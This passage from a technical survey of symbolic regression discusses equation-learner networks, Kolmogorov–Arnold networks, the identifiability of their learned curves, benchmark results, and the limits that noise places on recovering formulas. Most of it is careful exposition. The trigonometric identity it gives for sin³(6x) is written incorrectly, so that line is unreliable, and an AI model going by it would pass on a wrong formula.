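and for small x₂ the last factor is close to x₂. (Martius and Lampert print a slightly different sum, which doesn't vanish at x₂ = 0 as it should.) Within the range of the data, this changes the output by at most about 0.009, less than the noise. At x₂ = 6, however, the factor that should be 6 is only about 1.5.

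The approximation needs five active units and the true formula needs at least six, so the preference for simplicity led to the wrong function. If Martius and Lampert had measured simplicity by counting the nodes of an expression tree, x₂ cos θ would have been the simpler of the two.

In *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*, Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018) found that a little data from outside the training range is a better guide than sparsity for choosing a network. About 40 such measurements were enough to pick the right network from more than a hundred candidates. With these measurements, also taking sparsity into account made the selection worse.

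### Why division and exponentials are hard to train

The first equation learner could not divide, so it could not represent many laws of physics. Division is a problem for gradient descent, which trains these networks by moving each weight in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose a unit computes a/b, where a = 1 and the correct output is 1. If b is 0.01, the output is 100. The slope of a/b with respect to b is −a/b², or −10,000, and the slope of the squared error is about −2 million. A single data point can therefore move the weights far from good values. If b is −0.01, the output is −100, and gradient descent makes b more negative. This brings the output closer to zero but moves b away from its correct value of 1, which is on the other side of b = 0, where a/b becomes infinite.

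Sahoo and colleagues argue that the denominator only needs to cover one side of zero, because measured quantities don't become infinite. Their division unit outputs a/b if b is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Below the threshold the slope is zero, so training couldn't adjust b through the unit alone. They therefore add a penalty of θ − b, which pushes b back up. The threshold starts at 1 and falls as 1/√(t + 1), where t is the number of passes through the data, so it reaches 0.01 after about 10,000 passes.

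Every fifty passes, they also train the network on inputs without known outputs, drawn from the wider range where they want to make predictions. On these inputs, they penalise only denominators below the threshold and implausibly large outputs. This guards against formulas that work well on the data but produce extreme values just outside its range.

The fix limits which formulas the network can express. It allows division only in the output layer, which rules out formulas such as sin(x/y), and a denominator has to keep the same sign over the whole range of interest.

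Exponentials have no such break, but they grow too fast. As z goes from 1 to 10, e^z and its slope both rise from 2.7 to about 22,000. If one exponential feeds into another, an input of 7 gives a number too large for standard computer arithmetic. Logarithms and square roots are also undefined for negative inputs, which training can easily produce.

*Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2026) mentions a common workaround of using "protected" versions such as √|x| and log(|x| + ε). These keep training going, but they also add an absolute value to the operator set, and data from positive x alone cannot distinguish |x| from x.

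### Learning the function on each connection

Where an ordinary network has a weight on each connection, a KAN has an adjustable curve, and its units simply add:

y_j = φ_j1(x₁) + φ_j2(x₂) + … + φ_jn(x_n).

Each φ is a function of one variable, so we can plot it. In the original design it has the form

φ(x) = w_b · SiLU(x) + w_s · Σ c_m B_m(x),

where SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e^(−x)) is a smooth relative of ReLU. The second part is a spline, a curve made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly. Each B_m is a bump that covers only a few neighbouring pieces, so changing its weight c_m bends the curve in one place and leaves the rest alone. In Bagrow and Bongard's experiments, each curve of the standard KAN has 15 adjustable numbers.

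Addition is the only operator fixed in advance, and in principle this excludes almost nothing. Kolmogorov and Arnold proved in the 1950s that sums and one-variable functions are enough to write any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region. Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic—KAN*, stress that the theorem only guarantees that such a form exists, and doesn't single out one. For example, if x and y are positive, then

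xy = e^(ln x + ln y) = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)².

A KAN can multiply two positive numbers exactly in more than one way. With one hidden unit, it can use logarithms and an exponential on its connections. With two, it can use straight lines and parabolas. Both networks compute the same product, but by different mechanisms. A later version, MultKAN, adds units that multiply directly.

Turning a trained KAN into a formula takes two more steps. The first is pruning, in which the program removes the least important units, retrains the network with a sparsity penalty, and repeats. The second is naming. For each remaining curve, the program goes through a library of functions g, fits

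a · g(bx + c) + d

to points on the curve, and keeps the function that fits best.

The four constants make the naming unreliable. For instance, (2/b²)(1 − cos bx) approaches x² as b shrinks, and with b = 0.1 the two differ by less than 0.001 between −1 and 1. Even if the curve should be x², a small error in the spline can make cosine the better fit.

A spline may also learn a shape that resembles no named function. Bagrow and Bongard trained a standard KAN with multiplication on sin(x)/x. It predicted the function accurately, but none of its active curves was close to a sine, a reciprocal or any other short expression they tested.

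### Additive models and dependent inputs

An additive model has the form

y = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n),

where each f can have any shape. It is a KAN with a single layer and a single output. A person can understand the whole model by looking at n plots, because the effect of one input never depends on the others.

A one-layer KAN can only add functions of single inputs, which limits what it can fit. Bagrow and Bongard trained one-layer KANs on sin x + sin y² and on 2 sin x cos y. The fit was nearly perfect for the first function, which is additive, but no better than a constant for the second, which is a product. The product's inputs range from −π to π, so sin x and cos y each average to zero, and the best additive model is a constant.

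When an additive model does fit, are its curves unique? Suppose that f₁ + f₂ and g₁ + g₂ agree for every combination of x₁ and x₂. Then

f₁(x₁) − g₁(x₁) = g₂(x₂) − f₂(x₂).

The left side doesn't depend on x₂ and the right side doesn't depend on x₁, so both equal some constant. We can remove this freedom by centring the curves (requiring each one to average zero), which makes them unique.

This argument holds only if every combination of x₁ and x₂ is possible. If x₂ is always equal to x₁², we can add any function h(x₁²) to the first curve and subtract h(x₂) from the second without changing any prediction. Statisticians call this concurvity. The expression h(x₁²) − h(x₂) is zero on all the data, so by Scholl and colleagues' condition the model is not unique.

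An approximate dependence between inputs causes nearly the same problem. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both run from 0 to 10 but never differ by more than 0.1. Adding 3x₁ to the curve for x₁ and subtracting 3x₂ from the curve for x₂ changes the predictions by at most 0.3, but each curve by up to 30. If the measurements have errors of about 0.3, one analyst could report that y rises with x₂ and another that it falls.

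Such dependence often comes from the way people prepare data. To predict the strength of concrete, Bagrow and Bongard gave their networks the age of each sample and the logarithm of one plus that age. They also included the amounts of cement, slag and fly ash, and the total of the three. Any effect of age could appear in the curve for age, in the curve for its logarithm, or in both. In one of their fitted models, the four most important units used only the logarithm. This makes the model easier to read, but the data alone could not have ruled out the alternatives.

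In a deeper KAN, the problem arises even when the original inputs are independent. If one input x feeds five hidden units, the next layer receives five numbers that are all functions of x.

### What centring leaves open in a KAN

One might hope that centring would make the curves of a KAN unique too, at least up to the order of its units. Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, prove that it doesn't. They consider networks with one hidden layer,

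f(x) = Σ_q g_q(ψ_q1(x₁) + … + ψ_qd(x_d)),

where q numbers the hidden units, the inner functions ψ act on the inputs, and each outer function g acts on one unit's sum. All the functions average zero. At least three kinds of freedom remain.

**Scales can move between layers.** If we double all the inner functions of a unit and replace g(u) with g(u/2), the output stays the same. This does little harm to a formula, because the constants a and b in a·g(bx + c) + d can account for the change in scale, so a sine is still a sine.

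**With a single input, even the shapes of the inner and outer functions aren't uniquely determined.** For x between 0 and 1, x⁶ is both (x²)³ and (x³)². More generally, we can apply any continuous, strictly increasing function after the inner function and undo it in the outer one. Centring the inner function doesn't prevent this, because it only subtracts a constant that the outer function can add back.

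**Two units can split one function between them in infinitely many ways.** If both outer functions are straight lines, the network adds the two units together. One unit can then contribute x² + sin x and the other −sin x, apart from the constants needed for centring. The sum is x², but someone looking at the plots would see a sine in each unit and might take it for a real oscillation. The same could happen with any other function in place of the sine.

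Liu and colleagues also give conditions under which a single unit is identifiable. At least two inputs must have inner functions that aren't constant, all the functions must be continuous, and the outer function must always rise or always fall. Any two single-unit forms that meet these conditions and give the same output differ only in scale and added constants. Centring fixes the constants, and requiring the mean squares of the inner functions to add up to 1 fixes the scale except for an overall sign.

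The second input makes the difference because the inner part has to remain a sum. Write s and t for the contributions of the two inputs, and suppose that we try to bend their sum with a function h, as we could with a single input. The bent version must again be a sum, so

h(s + t) = A(s) + B(t).

If we change t by some amount, the right side changes by an amount that doesn't depend on s. So h changes equally over all steps of the same length, and since h is continuous, it must be a straight line. This means h only rescales its input and adds a constant.

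When x and y lie between 1 and 2, e^(ln x + ln y) satisfies these conditions, so it is essentially the only way to multiply x and y with one such unit. But a network with two units can still use the version with two parabolas, and Liu and colleagues leave the case of several units open. Since practical KANs have several units and often several layers, the theorem rarely applies to them directly.

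More data of the same kind won't determine the individual curves in a KAN. Liu and colleagues prove that a suitably fitted KAN's predictions approach the true function as the data increase, provided that a network of this form can express that function. But the individual curves need not converge. They could, for example, flip their signs every time we add data and refit.

### Naming each curve in context

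The curves are ambiguous and the naming step is unreliable, which suggests that two runs on the same data could easily end in different formulas. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this risk in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* by judging each name on how it affects the whole network.

Their greedy method takes the most important curve that is still a spline and tries replacing it with each of the 25 functions in the library. After each replacement, it retrains the entire network for 100 steps, records the error on held-out data and restores the old weights. It then keeps the function with the lowest error and moves on to the next curve. The method therefore passes over functions that match the curve well but disrupt later calculations. Each curve takes 2,500 training steps, compared with 200 for an ordinary round of training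 in their experiments.

Their less computationally demanding method starts with a weighted mixture of all 25 functions on each connection. Training concentrates the weight on a few of them, and the greedy method then chooses from the best five.

Sovrano and colleagues compared these methods with the standard naming step on ten physics formulas. They varied the network width, penalty strength, number of pruning cycles and random seed one at a time. Naming in context had the lowest median error on seven of the ten formulas. On the other three, the standard step did best when the curves were sums of smooth bell shapes instead of splines.

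The largest improvement was on the law of friction, a product of two variables. The median squared error fell from 9.49 with the standard step to 0.033 with the greedy method, and to 0.021 when the greedy method started from bell-shaped curves. On another formula, the greedy method had a mean error of 0.7 over three seeds, while the standard step had a mean error of about 1,300 and an even larger standard deviation. The method that needed less computation was less dependable and had no successful runs on two of the formulas in the comparison of seeds.

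These figures show that the error is lower and varies less, but not that the formulas agree. Sovrano and colleagues claim that their methods recover more consistent formulas, but they support this only by inspecting examples. They leave measuring agreement numerically to future work, for example by the overlap between operators or the number of edits that turn one expression tree into another.

The friction data come from an exact product, and the network has multiplication units, so a correct formula with well-fitted constants should have an error very close to zero. The median error was 0.021, so the typical run had either the wrong formula or inaccurate constants. Equality saturation could help check which by first merging equivalent expressions.

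### Named functions with a spline in reserve

Bagrow and Bongard introduce the named functions earlier, during training. In their softly symbolified KAN, or S2KAN, each curve is a sum of terms from a dictionary that contains a spline and functions such as x, sin x and 1/x. Each term has a gate that can close completely. The gates open and close at random during training, which also adjusts each gate's probability of being open. At the end, the network keeps the terms whose gates have a probability above one half.

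The training minimises

½ ln(error) + β · k · ln(n)/(2n),

where the error is the mean squared error, n is the number of data points and k is the expected number of adjustable numbers in use. A named function counts as 1 and a spline as 15. With 800 points and β = 1, a named function is worth keeping if it reduces the squared error by more than about 0.8%, while a spline has to reduce it by about 12%. So the network can fall back on a spline when the dictionary lacks the right function, but has a strong incentive to do without one.

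Bagrow and Bongard define symbolic fidelity as the share of a network's active curves that a short expression can match closely. In the table, a curve counts as matched if a single named function fits it to within 1% of the curve's standard deviation. The values are medians over thirty fits for each data set.

| Data | Curves in use, KAN | Curves in use, S2KAN | Fidelity, KAN | Fidelity, S2KAN | R², KAN | R², S2KAN |
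|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from wing sections | 30 | 26 | 10.5% | 22.4% | 0.911 | 0.912 |
| Strength of concrete | 448 | 61 | 0% | 77.8% | 0.915 | 0.894 |
| Power plant output | 25 | 16 | 0% | 35.5% | 0.932 | 0.937 |
| Superconductor temperature | 30 | 16 | 0% | 19.4% | 0.696 | 0.682 |

S2KAN uses fewer curves, and more of them are named functions, with little loss of accuracy. But a network of 61 curves is still hard to read as a whole, and Bagrow and Bongard acknowledge that fidelity does not measure how readable the combined expression is.

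High fidelity also doesn't guarantee that a network has recovered the right formula. The experiments also included sin(x²)·cos(x) − 1, which Makke and Chawla had fitted with a polynomial. A KAN with a single curve scored 100% fidelity when the matching expression could have two terms, because a sum of two simple functions comes within 1% of this product between −1 and 1. With a hidden layer that included multiplication, S2KAN also scored 100%, but although each curve matched a named expression, the network as a whole had not learned the function. Its median R² over ten runs was only 0.80, and in a quarter of the runs R² was below about 0.27.

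An operator's name can suggest the wrong interpretation, even in an accurate model. The concrete model described earlier represents the main effect of age with two trigonometric terms, but this doesn't mean that concrete strengthens and weakens in cycles. Over the first year, the resulting curve rises more and more slowly, as the strength of real concrete does.

Bagrow and Bongard's main results show how much error, size and fidelity vary between runs, but provide less evidence about whether different runs produce the same formula. Some of their experiments provide indirect evidence. When they left 1/x out of the dictionary and trained on sin(x)/x again, the spline learned the missing 1/x almost exactly in three of five runs, which the standard KAN never did. The other two runs broke the function down in some other way.

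Bagrow and Bongard also trained S2KAN on a chaotic model of three species in a food chain. All ten runs used the same data, and their errors in predicting the next step were typically a few parts in ten thousand. They then let each model run on its own and measured how fast two nearly identical starting states move apart. The true rate is 0.0081, and a positive rate indicates chaos. With β = 1, the rates in the middle half of the runs ranged from about zero to 0.0077. Some runs had therefore learned chaotic dynamics and others had not, so their formulas were different functions. The standard KAN's runs also varied a good deal, from 0.0009 to 0.0086.

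### One operator per unit

Symbolic-KAN, proposed by Faroughi and colleagues, uses a library of known functions instead of splines. Each unit starts with several weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a mixture of library functions to each sum. During training, a falling "temperature" setting concentrates each mixture on fewer functions. The program then keeps one function and one weighted sum per unit, deletes the rest and refits the remaining constants. Optional gates can remove whole units. Each unit in the finished network applies one known operator to a weighted sum, so the network is closer to an equation learner than to a KAN. Unlike in an equation learner, training chooses each unit's operator.

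On data from y = x², the network kept the identity in one layer and a square in the next, and its relative error was about 0.001%. On a harder target, sin(3x)/(1 + x²) + 0.4 cos(5x), it selected sines, a cosine, a square and 1/(1 + x²), which Faroughi and colleagues regard as a sign that it had captured the main components. But the network has no multiplication units, and it nested these functions in layers instead of multiplying the sine by 1/(1 + x²). The result was an approximation made of familiar functions, with an error of 0.8%.

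Faroughi and colleagues fit the same function on two intervals, though they don't report repeated runs with different seeds. The function was sin³(6x), the solution of a reaction-diffusion equation, and the network had four layers of six units. On the interval from −2 to 2, 13 of the 24 units became sines or cosines, and the first layer consisted of a cosine, two exponentials and three squares. On the interval from −4 to 4, 21 units became sines or cosines, and the first layer had no exponentials or squares. The relative errors were 0.06% and 0.9%, respectively.

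Faroughi and colleagues take the growing share of trigonometric functions as evidence that the network is uncovering the right representation. However, there is a much shorter one. Since

sin³(6x) = ¾ sin(18x + π) / 3 + ¾ sin(6x),

two sine units in a single layer would be enough. The network couldn't shrink to this size, because the researchers had switched off the gates that remove whole units. Each unit computes a function that we can name, but the choice of functions changed with the interval, and a formula with 24 nested units gives a reader little idea that the answer is the cube of a sine.

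## How much predictive accuracy does the restriction cost?

A restricted model can predict badly either because its operators cannot express the target or because the search missed a formula they can express. The one-layer KANs in the previous section could not express 2 sin x cos y, so a longer search would not have helped. Martius and Lampert's equation learner had the operators it needed for one formula, but its search usually found only an approximation.

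To separate the two costs, let L(f) be the average error of a model f on new data. Let f₀ be the true function, f₁ the best model in the restricted class, f₂ the model in the class that fits the training data most closely, and f₃ the model that the program returns. Then

L(f₃) − L(f₀) = [L(f₁) − L(f₀)] + [L(f₂) − L(f₁)] + [L(f₃) − L(f₂)].

The three brackets are the class error, the overfitting and the search error. Narrowing the class never lowers the class error, but it usually reduces overfitting. Suppose we fit a weighted sum of p terms to N measurements by least squares, and the noise has variance s². If the terms can express the target, the average squared gap between the fitted and true values at the measured points is s²p/N. With 50 measurements and s = 1, this is 0.04 for two terms and 0.4 for twenty. The two-term model could therefore have a class error of up to 0.36 and still predict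 at least as well as the twenty-term model. With 5,000 measurements, the figures fall to 0.0004 and 0.004, and a class error of 0.01 is enough to make the two-term model worse.

Restricting what a model may compute is most likely to improve accuracy when data are scarce and noisy, and most likely to reduce it when data are plentiful and the target is complicated. It can also improve accuracy outside the range of the data, but only if the formula is correct.

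### The 2021 baseline

The usual reference point is SRBench, a public benchmark. *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2021) uses it to compare 14 symbolic regression methods with 7 other machine-learning methods on 252 problems. In 122 "black-box" problems, the methods received a table of data and had to predict held-out rows. In the other 130, they had to recover known formulas, 116 from Feynman's physics lectures and 14 from Strogatz's textbook on dynamical systems.

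On many of the black-box problems, the best formulas were much smaller than boosted trees and about as accurate. Boosted trees combine hundreds of small decision trees and are among the strongest methods for tabular data. The most accurate symbolic methods mostly combined evolutionary search with careful fitting of constants, so some of the poor results of older programs were failures to find better formulas.

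This evidence is narrower than one might expect from the number of problems. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports that 62 of the 122 black-box problems are variants of the Friedman problems, a family of synthetic data sets. A method that happens to suit this family has an advantage on about half of the black-box problems.

SRBench measures success on the known formulas in two ways. The accuracy solution rate is the share of runs with R² above 0.999 on held-out data. The symbolic solution rate is the share that return the true formula, give or take an added constant or a constant factor, so 2 sin x counts as a solution if the data came from sin x. Without noise, AI Feynman had the highest symbolic solution rate on the Feynman problems, at 55.8%, and an evolutionary program called GP-GOMEA had the highest on the Strogatz problems, at 29.5%. AI Feynman had some advantage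 on the Feynman problems, since its developers compiled those equations. With noisy data, La Cava and colleagues found that deep learning and evolutionary methods recovered exact formulas about equally often.

These rates also depend on how the benchmark chooses its inputs. The original Feynman benchmark samples each variable uniformly from a convenient range, while a later version uses physically realistic ranges. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) lists AI Feynman as solving about a third of the later version's 30 easy equations and at most 6% of its 50 hard ones, whether success is measured numerically or symbolically.

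### The 2025 revision

In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) rebuilt SRBench with 25 symbolic methods, 24 data sets and 30 runs per data set. They dropped black-box data sets on which linear regression, or every method in the original benchmark, had reached an R² of 0.99. They then chose 12 dissimilar data sets from the rest, with Friedman problems making up at most a quarter. According to Cava Lab's *SRBench* page, this version is still the current edition. It compares symbolic methods only with one another, so it doesn't update the 2021 comparison with boosted trees.

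No method did best on every data set, and some that did poorly overall came first on particular ones. In one case, the method FFX was the most accurate, but Rils-rols came close with a smaller formula.

The other 12 data sets contain measurements or simulations of phenomena such as planetary orbits, the brightness of stars and the pressure of gases. They are small, with 6 to 236 rows. No program found a formula that was both shorter and more accurate than the accepted one on almost any of them. Only one program recovered a law from first principles, which was Leavitt's relation between the brightness of a pulsating star and the length of its cycle.

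Newer methods have improved on these results. Otte, Franke and Hutter (2026), in *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment*, trained a transformer on tens of millions of artificial data sets to propose formulas directly for a new one. It had the best average rank for accuracy on the black-box track. They trained three versions with different penalties on formula size, and heavier penalties gave smaller formulas with larger errors. All three versions lie on the Pareto front of average size and error, along with only two other methods. So even the best current symbolic methods still give up some accuracy for shorter formulas on these data, although an average over twelve data sets doesn't show how much accuracy a user would lose on a different one.

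### How much of the failure is search error?

The known-formula problems help answer this because the operators can express every target, which makes the class error zero. Any failure on exact and sufficiently varied data therefore comes from the search or from the rule that picks the final formula.

By that standard, much of the 2021 shortfall was search error. *Vitrify Exact Learning* (2026) reports a symbolic solution rate of 74.1% on the noiseless Feynman problems under SRBench's protocol, and solved all 14 Strogatz problems. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) claims exact recovery of all 120 equations in its version of the Feynman set. *MorphingNet* (2026) reports accuracy solution rates instead. These are the developers' own figures, and the last column is for noise with a standard deviation one tenth of the target's typical size:

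| Method | Measure of success | No noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vitrify Exact Learning* | True formula, 116 Feynman problems | 74.1% | 0% |
| *NestyNet. III* | True formula, 120 Feynman problems | 100% | close to half |
| *MorphingNet* | R² above 0.999, all 130 problems | 97.0% | 70.1% |

Noise affects methods very differently. With 0.1% noise, the score in *Vitrify Exact Learning* fell to 0.9%, as one might expect of a method designed for exact data. But *NestyNet. III* still recovered close to half of the formulas with 10% noise, so the noisy data must have contained enough information to find them. How a method chooses its final formula also matters. With 10% noise, MorphingNet's accuracy solution rate was 70.1%, but it would have been 33.2% with a simpler selection rule that ignores the noise.

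*SMILE* (2026) uses a shallow network of operators, which favours exact recovery but lowers its accuracy solution rate on the Feynman problems below that of the best competing methods. On the Strogatz problems, its accuracy solution rate fell by at most 20% between no noise and the highest noise level, while PySR's fell by about 70%.

### Near-perfect predictions from a wrong formula

A model with an R² of 0.999 can still have a typical error of about 3% of the target's standard deviation. The cubic x − x³/6, used earlier to approximate sin x, has an R² of 0.99998 between −1 and 1, so it easily passes the accuracy test even though it fails outside that range.

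A formula can also pass an accuracy test by having many operations and constants. The median formula behind MorphingNet's 97% had 59 operations and 216 constants, while Coulomb's law has four operations and one constant. Although every operator in such a formula is known, the formula is closer to a small neural network than to a law of physics. The developers apply a further step to recover a simpler structure.

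Kepler's third law gives a shorter example. If we measure a planet's distance from the Sun, a, in units of the Earth's distance, its orbital period is a^(3/2) years. The formula on the front closest to this law in Aldeia and colleagues' results was

1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78,

with an R² of 1.00 after rounding. Here both distance and period are standardised, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The data set has six rows, presumably the six planets that Kepler knew, from Mercury to Saturn. Because tanh never exceeds 1, the formula never exceeds 2.76, and converting this back gives a period of less than 40 years. Uranus takes 84. The formula fits six planets almost perfectly and fails on the seventh.

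In systems of several equations, a wrong formula can fit exactly. Suppose that x and y are the shares of a population that are healthy and infected, so x + y = 1. Then dx/dt = −kxy and dx/dt = −kx(1 − x) produce the same curve. Only the first describes infection through contact between the two groups, and the two equations produce different curves if a third group appears, because y no longer equals 1 − x.

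*SysBio-SR* (Rao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on models from the biological literature. The benchmark has 198 systems of equations, and for 161 of them it also scores whether a program found the right reactions. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted terms that are correct with the share of true terms that the program found. For example, a model with two of three true terms and one false term scores 0.67. On one system, several programs reproduced the curves with an R² of about 1.0, but their F1 scores ranged from 0, which means no correct terms, to 0.67.

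Rao and colleagues then built a program that considers only reactions with standard biological rate laws. Compared with the strongest existing method, it improved R² for predictions from new starting conditions by 19.2% and the F1 score for reactions by 14.3%. Here a narrower class of models gave better predictions and better explanations. But the program had an advantage in this test, because most of the benchmark's systems use those same rate laws.

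Tests of whether a method found the right formula can also be wrong. *Vitrify Exact Learning* reports 20 Feynman problems where the expression it found agreed with the held-out data to nine decimal places but failed SRBench's symbolic test. Some of these expressions may be equivalent to the right formula in ways the algebra software did not recognise.

### Problems that a language model cannot recite

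Language models' training data includes physics textbooks, so a model given variables named for charge and distance can write down Coulomb's law without using the data. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 239 problems designed to prevent this.

Of the problems, 111 are Feynman equations solved for a different variable. Coulomb's law, for instance, could become r = √(kq₁q₂/F), a form that textbooks rarely print. Problems that a language model could solve without data were discarded. The other 128 problems combine familiar scientific terms with invented ones. In a chemical reaction, the familiar term might be −kA, where A is a concentration, and the invented one kA²/(1 + βA⁴). Two experts checked that the results were plausible.

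A second language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer had the same form as the true equation, ignoring the values of the constants. It agreed with human judges on 94.6% of 130 sample problems. An answer counted as numerically accurate if its error was no more than 10% at every test point.

LLM-SR had the best symbolic accuracy on the rearranged equations, at 31.5%. In this program, a language model writes formulas as short pieces of code and improves them by evolutionary search. The same language model scored 7.2% without access to the data. On the problems with invented terms, the headline figure of 28.1% comes from materials science alone. If we weight the four sciences by their number of problems, no method exceeds about 14%.

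Good predictions were much more common than correct formulas. On the materials problems, LLM-SR was numerically accurate in 88% of cases with either of two language models, but its symbolic accuracy was 4% with one and 20% with the other. Every method did worse outside the range of the training data. The methods that found more of the true formulas tended to predict better there, so recovering the formula is useful even to someone who only wants predictions.

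Results from 2026 mostly report numerical accuracy, and with different tolerances:

- *MOT-SR* (2026) reports 86.1% on the chemistry problems with invented terms.
- *Coupled Harness--Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) lists LLM-SR, now with a much larger language model, at 41.1% within a 1% error and 18.1% within 0.1% on the problems with invented terms.
- *RISR* (2026) gives 7.75% within a 1% error, and none within 0.1%, for a formula search that relies on a mid-sized language model alone.

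These figures can't be compared with the 31.5%, which measures something else. For symbolic accuracy, *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) used GPT-5 as the judge and found single-digit percentages for all the methods it compared. The drop from 2025 may be partly due to a stricter judge. Most of the language models in these tests are small or date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

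### When noise makes recovery impossible

A better search cannot recover the true formula if a wrong one scores better on the data. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) asked how much noise it takes for this to happen. They generated data from known formulas, added noise, and sampled candidate formulas with the Bayesian Machine Scientist. They call the true formula learnable if no other formula gives a shorter combined description of itself and the data.

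As the noise grows, the true formula's better fit matters less and its length matters more. Eventually a constant, the simplest model of all, gives a shorter description. Let V be the variance of the true function over the measured range, s² the variance of the noise, N the number of measurements and k the number of constants in the formula. If the formula itself takes D more bits to write down than a constant does, it has the shorter total description when

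(N/2) · log₂(1 + V/s²) > D + ((k − 1)/2) · log₂ N.

The left side is the number of bits saved by the better fit, and the right side is the number of extra bits needed to describe the formula and its constants. Suppose the true formula has three constants and D = 30, or ten extra nodes at three bits each. With 25 measurements, the constant model is preferred to the true formula once the noise exceeds about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the true function. The threshold rises to about 1.2 times with 100 measurements and about 2.6 times with 400. Enough data therefore makes the true formula learnable at any fixed level of noise.

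This limit is an upper bound, because another wrong formula may score better than the true one before the constant does. The same inequality applies to any such rival if V is the mean squared difference between it and the true formula. For example, if the noise is 10% of the function's standard deviation and the rival differs from the true formula by only 1% of that standard deviation, the true formula's better fit saves 0.7 bits over a hundred measurements, so a rival that is one node shorter scores better. Over ten thousand measurements, the better fit saves 72 bits.

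In the experiments, the change was fairly sudden. For one formula with 100 measurements, the true formula always had the shortest description when the noise was below about 0.6, and almost never when it was above 2. In between, the outcome depended on the data set, and Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues found signs of a Rashomon set of other formulas that had shorter descriptions than both the true formula and the constant.

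The claim that no method can recover the formula therefore applies only to methods that rely on the data and the same prior preferences among formulas. A physicist who knows each variable's units can rule out many rival formulas, which in effect lowers D.

They also compared the predictions with those of a neural network with four hidden layers of ten ReLU units. With heavy noise, the two were about equally good, because the noise caused nearly all the error. With little noise, the formula's error kept falling as the noise fell, but the network's levelled off because it could only interpolate between the measurements, where the formula was still exact. At intermediate noise levels, where the true formula could only sometimes be learned, the learned formulas also predicted less well than they could have.

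This is the clearest case of a restriction improving accuracy, but the data came from short formulas. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues do not establish how well such models would do when the true function has no short formula, as is usual outside physics.

### Tables, images and text

Additive models also do well on tabular data. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on twenty tabular data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Restricting a KAN further, to Bagrow and Bongard's named functions, reduced accuracy only slightly on four tabular data sets.

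*KAN or MLP: A Fairer Comparison* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared KANs with ordinary networks that had the same number of parameters or used the same amount of computation. The ordinary networks were generally better at tabular, image, text and audio tasks, and the KANs were better only at fitting symbolic formulas. Most of that advantage came from the KANs' splines, since ordinary networks with spline activations matched or beat the KANs on formulas.

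For images and text, the class error of an additive model is large, because the meaning of one pixel or word depends on the others. Suppose a model must tell cats from dogs in black-and-white images, including negatives in which black and white are swapped. An additive model gives each pixel one score for black and another for white, and adds up the scores. An image and its negative together use both scores of every pixel, so their totals add up to the same number C whatever the picture shows. If a cat and its negative both score above the threshold t, then C is greater than 2t. If a dog and its negative both score below t, then C is less than 2t. C can't be both, so the model gets at least one of the four images wrong.

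The same thing happens with negation. If a model adds up scores for words and rates "good" above "bad", it must also rate "not good" above "not bad".

Formulas that allow nesting and multiplication can express these interactions, but searching for a good formula becomes difficult as the number of inputs grows. The tables in the 2025 edition of SRBench have at most 50 input columns, and the formulas on which Otte and colleagues trained their transformer use at most 11 variables. By comparison, a handwritten digit in MNIST has 784 pixels. Milder restrictions work at larger scales, though language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero still lose some capability.

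### Why accurate simple models often exist

Breiman thought that simplicity and accuracy conflict. Rudin replies that this is not true in general, and that by "simple" he seems to have meant only linear models and unoptimised decision trees. Her argument, developed with Semenova and Parr, starts from the Rashomon effect.

The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in a class that belong to the Rashomon set. Suppose that a large class of complicated models has a ratio r, and that it contains a smaller class of m simple models. If the simple models are spread through the large class as if someone had drawn them at random, the probability that none of them is in the Rashomon set is about

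(1 − r)^m.

If only one model in a thousand is accurate (r = 0.1%) and there are 5,000 simple models, the chance that none of the simple models is accurate is less than 1%. So an accurate simple model almost certainly exists. Calculating r, the Rashomon ratio, is usually impractical, but comparing algorithms gives an indirect sign of its size. In experiments by Semenova, Rudin and Parr, very different algorithms reached about the same accuracy on data sets with a large Rashomon ratio. So if boosted trees, a neural network and a linear model all perform alike, it is worth looking for a simple model.

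Simple models aren't a random sample. If the target depends on an interaction, every additive model may fail to capture it, however many there are. Semenova and colleagues therefore also give a version of the argument that doesn't assume random sampling. It requires the Rashomon set to contain a whole neighbourhood of similar models, and the simple class to have a member in every neighbourhood of that size. Whether a given operator set meets this condition depends on the problem.

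The argument also implies that simplicity may not settle which explanation is right. The expected number of simple models in the Rashomon set is r·m, which is 5 in the example above and would be 100 with 100,000 simple models. The same conditions that make one accurate simple model likely also make many likely, and these models may rely on different inputs.

A more serious objection is that most of the evidence comes from tables with noisy outcomes, such as whether a patient returns to hospital or a borrower repays a loan. Noise makes Rashomon sets larger. Suppose that an ideal rule predicts yes or no, but chance reverses the actual outcome in a fraction ρ of cases. A model that disagrees with the ideal rule in a fraction d of cases then has an error rate of

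ρ + d(1 − 2ρ).

If the noise rate ρ is 40%, a model that disagrees with the ideal rule in 5% of cases has an error rate of 41%, one percentage point above the best possible. Without noise, the same model would be five points worse than the best. Far more models, including simple ones, therefore come within one point of the best when there is noise. People label most photographs and complete most sentences with little disagreement, so images and text have much less noise to hide a simple model's errors.

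## Can a trained network be translated into formulas?

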